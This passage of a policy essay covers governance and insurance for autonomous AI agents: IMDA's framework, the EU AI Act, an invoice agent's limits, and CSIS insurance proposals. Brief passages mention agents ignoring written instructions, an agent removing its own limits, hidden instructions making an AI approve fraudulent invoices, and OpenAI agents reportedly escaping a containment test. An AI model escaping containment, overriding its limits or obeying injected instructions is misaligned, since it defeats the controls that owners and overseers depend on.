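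IMDA's *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026) distinguishes an agent's autonomy from its "action-space", the range of actions its tools and permissions allow. In a risk assessment, autonomy counts towards the likelihood of harm, while the scope of the agent's actions and how easily the company can reverse them count towards its impact. This division is useful but slightly too neat, because an unsupervised agent can also increase the impact by repeating a mistake before anyone notices.

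IMDA advises companies to require approval for high-stakes, irreversible or unusual actions. It lists payments as irreversible, which, taken literally, would put every invoice at step 3. But it also describes having people approve only payments above a set amount, so a company could still choose step 4. Either way, the software should enforce the limits, since an agent may ignore a written instruction. The software should also refuse an action by default if the approver is unreachable.

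The framework's case studies include Dayos, an automation company that assigned its internal IT requests to an agent. Dayos scored each type of request on how bad an error would be, whether the company could undo it, and whether human review was practical.

| Share of requests | Examples | What the agent may do |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 60% | Password resets, access requests | Resolve them without an engineer. A reviewer audits a sample every two weeks |
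| 30% | Failed connections between systems | Diagnose the problem and propose a fix for an engineer to approve |
| 10% | Security changes, updates to live software | Nothing |

Dayos gives its agent less autonomy where errors would do more damage, so an insurer would need to know three autonomy levels for the agent, not one. Dayos's scoring wrongly treats password resets as fully reversible. If the person asking is an impostor, a second reset won't recover any data the impostor has already copied.

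### The EU AI Act

Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires human oversight only for systems the Act classes as high-risk. The current text in the European Commission's *Article 14* requires this oversight to be "commensurate with the risks, level of autonomy and context of use". The people overseeing a system must be able to understand its limits, notice when it malfunctions, override its output and stop it. They must also stay aware of automation bias. For remote biometric identification, two qualified people must generally confirm a match before the deployer acts on it.

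Autonomy therefore affects how much oversight a high-risk system needs. It has much less effect on whether the system is high-risk, which depends mainly on what the system is for. The list of high-risk uses, reproduced in Statewatch's *Annex I*, includes biometrics, critical infrastructure and recruitment, but not software development in general.

The European Commission's *Employment* page gives an automated tool for matching and ranking job candidates as an example of a high-risk system. McCann FitzGerald's *Employment Spotlight* says that, under the Commission's draft guidelines, "human involvement alone does not change the classification", so an employer can't avoid it just by having a recruiter make the final choice. The type of involvement can be evidence that the system does only narrow or preparatory work, but DLA Piper's *EU Commission publishes draft guidelines on high-risk AI*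 notes that tools that materially influence employment decisions may still be high-risk.

| System | Closest step | High-risk under the Act? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Tool that ranks job applicants for a recruiter | 1 | Yes |
| Coding agent that writes and releases software unsupervised | 5 | Usually not |
| Invoice agent that pays any supplier | 5 | Usually not |
| Invoice agent that also rates the clerks' performance | Any | Probably |

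This ranking reverses the order an autonomy scale would give, but it suits a law meant to protect health, safety and fundamental rights. A biased ranking of job candidates could keep thousands of people out of work even though a recruiter makes every decision, while the invoice agent mainly puts its owner's money at risk. An insurer shouldn't substitute the Act's categories for its own assessment, because an agent outside the high-risk category could produce the largest claim.

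Article 14 doesn't bind anyone yet. The high-risk rules were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but six days before that date an amendment known as the AI Omnibus postponed them, according to the National Law Review. Under the amended text in *Article 113 entry into force and application*, the rules will apply to stand-alone systems, such as hiring tools, from 2 December 2027, and to AI in regulated products, such as medical devices, from 2 August 2028.

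### A procedure for one company

A company can set its own rules without waiting for regulators. It would begin by listing all its agents, including those that came with purchased software and those that employees set up themselves. IMDA recommends a central register for this purpose. The invoice agent's entry might look like this:

| Item | Entry |
| --- | --- |
| Owner | The head of accounts payable, by name |
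| Autonomy | Step 4. The clerk can't switch on a higher mode |
| Authority | Pays known suppliers, up to $20,000 a day in total. Can't add suppliers or change bank details |
| Exposure to outsiders | Reads suppliers' emails and attachments |
| Approval needed | Any payment above the ceiling, and the first payment after a change of bank details |
| Evidence | Date and results of the last test, and the model version tested |
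| Grounds for withdrawal | A payment to an unverified account, or an attempt to exceed a limit |

IMDA would let a company tie an agent to a person, a department or a supervising agent. A named person is the safest choice of owner, because a supervising agent can't be held responsible for a loss, and people in a department may each assume that someone else is watching the agent. The owner should be able to switch the agent off without asking anyone.

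In the earlier example, a clerk's review was worth its cost for any payment above about $740. A $5,000 ceiling on unreviewed payments is therefore too high, since reviewing a $4,000 payment would cost $3.33 and prevent an expected loss of $18. The company should lower the ceiling towards $740, unless the extra reviews would make the clerk noticeably less careful with large payments.

A limit can also depend on what the company expects to pay. Terminal 3, a data-privacy company in Hong Kong, uses an agent to run its payroll. Before each monthly run, the human resources director sets a ceiling equal to base salaries plus a margin, and the hardware blocks anything beyond it. This ceiling would stop the agent from paying everyone twice, whereas a large fixed one might not.

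A company should expand an AI agent's authority only when it has evidence that the agent can handle more. GovTech, Singapore's government technology agency, first gave coding agents only to its own staff, for lower-risk systems and without connections to outside tools. It is now extending them to other agencies, after adding central logging and testing its safeguards. Utah's prescribing pilot similarly loosens supervision.

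Suppose the company will raise the invoice agent's ceiling once it is reasonably sure that fewer than 1% of payments are wrong. A careful check of 1,000 payments that found 5 errors wouldn't be enough, because the true rate could still be nearly 1.2%. If the company found 10 errors in 2,000 payments, the rate would probably be below about 0.9%. At 40 payments a day, the agent would take 50 working days to make 2,000 payments. The company should repeat its tests after each model update.

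**Withdrawal.** After a serious error, the owner should move the agent back to step 3 immediately, then look for the cause. The agent would return to step 4 only after a fix and a new run of checked payments. If the cause might also affect approved payments, the owner should stop the agent completely. This works only if someone can still pay invoices by hand, and IMDA warns that employees may lose such skills when agents take over routine work.

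### Should anyone build fully autonomous agents?

Some researchers would forbid the top of the scale. In *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed*, Mitchell and colleagues argue that the risks to people grow as users hand over more control, and that risks to human safety are the most worrying. They define a fully autonomous agent as one that can write and run its own code without limits set in advance. They see better trade-offs at lower levels, where people keep some control.

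In a nuclear false alarm in 1980, American computers indicated that more than 2,000 Soviet missiles were on their way. People discovered the mistake by comparing different warning systems. An automated system with the power to retaliate might have done so before anyone found the mistake.

One reply is that autonomy within firm limits can be safer than poor supervision. The people who caught the false alarm had an independent source of information, whereas a clerk with 24 seconds per invoice may have only the agent's summary. In Anthropic's test, an automated check stopped dangerous commands far more often than people did. Feng and colleagues add that users may introduce errors if the material is too complex for them, and that full autonomy may be justified in a closed environment, where the agent can't affect the outside world.

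This reply defends step 4 well, but Mitchell and colleagues aren't asking for a ban on agents with firm limits. It works much less well for an agent that can remove its own limits, because the limits are what make it safe. OpenAI's agents escaped from a test environment meant to contain them, so the danger isn't hypothetical. Giving up step 5 might also cost many businesses little. In the invoice example, step 4 cost far less than step 5 once losses and wages were added together.

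### Insurance as a form of regulation

Insurers can stop an activity that no law forbids. *The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption*, a paper from the Washington think tank CSIS, gives the example of Iranian oil. In 2012 the United States and its European allies cut off access to liability insurance for tankers carrying Iranian oil. Nearly all major oil ports require that insurance, so Iran's exports plummeted.

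Insurers can also raise safety standards. American fire insurers founded the National Fire Protection Association in 1896, and state and local governments usually adopt its model codes. CSIS argues that most insurers are "regulating by withdrawal" on AI, because they exclude it from policies without telling customers which precautions would qualify them for cover. This describes general liability insurance better than cyber insurance, where insurers have added few AI exclusions. CSIS makes four proposals for changing insurers' approach.

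NIST would collect voluntary, anonymous reports in an incident database, modeled on the system NASA has run for American aviation since 1976. Pilots report near misses to NASA because they get confidentiality and some protection from penalties. A separate law would require reports of severe incidents in healthcare and critical infrastructure. CSIS thinks AI incidents are safer to disclose than software flaws, since attackers learn little from the fact that an AI system approved a fraudulent invoice. But they could learn a lot from a report that quoted the hidden instructions that made it do so. The database would also need usage figures before insurers could calculate accident rates.

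A working group of state insurance commissioners and federal agencies would recommend how broad AI exclusions should be and map the gaps they leave. It would also set a deadline for insurers to declare whether each line of insurance covers AI, excludes it or doesn't mention it. This is somewhat urgent because Verisk, whose forms many American insurers use, confirmed in July 2026 that it was considering exclusions for agentic AI. A scale could help regulators keep such an exclusion narrow. For example, the exclusion might remove cover for unlimited payments that nobody approved but keep it for payments under a fixed ceiling.

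**A federal backstop** would help pay for a catastrophe that private insurers can't absorb, such as the failure of a widely used model. CSIS prefers the American arrangement for nuclear accidents, in which each operator carries its own insurance, the whole industry pays for a second layer after an accident, and the government backs both layers. It cites an outline of a similar scheme for AI, with about $500 million of private cover and an industry pool in the low tens of billions. A pool of that size would roughly cover the earlier example of a shared failure, in which 10,000 companies lost a total of $20 billion.

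**Licensed verifiers.** Fathom, a nonprofit that also paid for the CSIS paper, proposed that governments license independent organisations to check AI systems against measurable standards. Connecticut will license up to five in a pilot that starts in July 2027, and companies that pass will be able to use the result as evidence in lawsuits. An Ohio bill would go further by having courts presume that a verified company isn't liable for the type of harm the verifier checked, unless there is clear evidence of serious misconduct.

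Gabriel Weil, a co-author of *Insuring emerging risks from AI*, objects that developers would choose and pay their own verifiers, the same conflict of interest that critics see in AIUC-1. CSIS replies that verifiers would need a public licence and that their staff couldn't own shares in the companies they check. Those rules would help, but a verifier known for being strict could still lose customers. The licensing authority could prevent this by assigning verifiers to developers.

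Illinois and New York require developers of the most advanced AI models to get outside audits. CSIS points out that neither state licenses the auditors or sets standards for their independence. These audits may show how well a developer controls its models, but an insurer would still have to check how a customer had set up its invoice agent.

The insurance-law scholars Kenneth Abraham and Catherine Sharkey think fears about AI's insurability are exaggerated. They point out that existing policies pay some AI claims, and they expect a dedicated market to develop as it did for cyber risks. CSIS answers that its first, second and fourth proposals would speed up that market's development, and that the backstop would cost nothing if no catastrophe happened. The claim about cost is too optimistic, because a promise of government money could encourage insurers to ignore their dependence on one model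 provider long before anything went wrong. CSIS itself mentions evidence that the federal terrorism insurance scheme created moral hazard.

### Mutual pools

Afroze suggests that companies could also insure one another against AI risks through mutual pools, similar to the clubs through which shipowners share their liabilities. Members would pay for each other's mistakes, so they would have a reason to insist on spending limits and share their incident records. The pools could also cover agents that commercial insurers exclude.

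A pool would work well for ordinary errors but badly for a failure that hit all members at once. With 500 members running the invoice agent at step 4, losses would total about $18 million in a normal year. If a faulty model cost each member $2 million, the pool would owe $1 billion. It would need reinsurance, a government backstop, or members who used different models.

### Compulsory cover

Governments could require insurance for agents above a given level of autonomy, as they do for cars. Massachusetts made motor liability insurance compulsory in 1927, and every other state except New Hampshire eventually followed. Insurance would let people harmed by an agent recover money even if its deployer went bankrupt. Careless companies couldn't save money by going uninsured, and insurers would have a reason to inspect agents that nobody else checks.

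These arguments apply mainly to harm to outsiders, such as a supplier defamed by the invoice agent, because they never agreed to the risk. The government has much less reason to make a company insure against losing its own $400,000, because the company chose how much authority to give the agent.

The main difficulty is that insurers may not sell the cover that the law requires. CSIS reports that specialist AI policies cover at most $25 million to $50 million per customer, and that even OpenAI can reportedly get only about $300 million. A law requiring $100 million of cover for every agent at step 5 would in effect ban step 5 for most companies. More companies could meet a $1 million requirement, but insurers might exclude the most likely losses. Unless the law also set minimum terms, a policy that excluded prompt injection would satisfy it but would not pay a supplier harmed by such an attack.

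A government could try to increase the supply of cover first. In March 2026 four Chinese government bodies issued guidelines that made AI a priority for specialised insurance, supported by a national system of risk reserves. China's largest property insurer is state-controlled, so other countries can't easily copy this approach. American states take a more modest approach with drivers whom no insurer will accept, assigning them to an insurer or a shared pool.

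An agent's step on the scale would also be a poor trigger for compulsory insurance on its own, because a company whose agent makes large payments could avoid the duty by adding token approvals. A better rule would depend on how much harm the agent could do to outsiders, and would set the required coverage limit at a level several insurers already offer. Until insurers offer such coverage on reasonable terms, the government could require large deployers to set aside money for claims instead.
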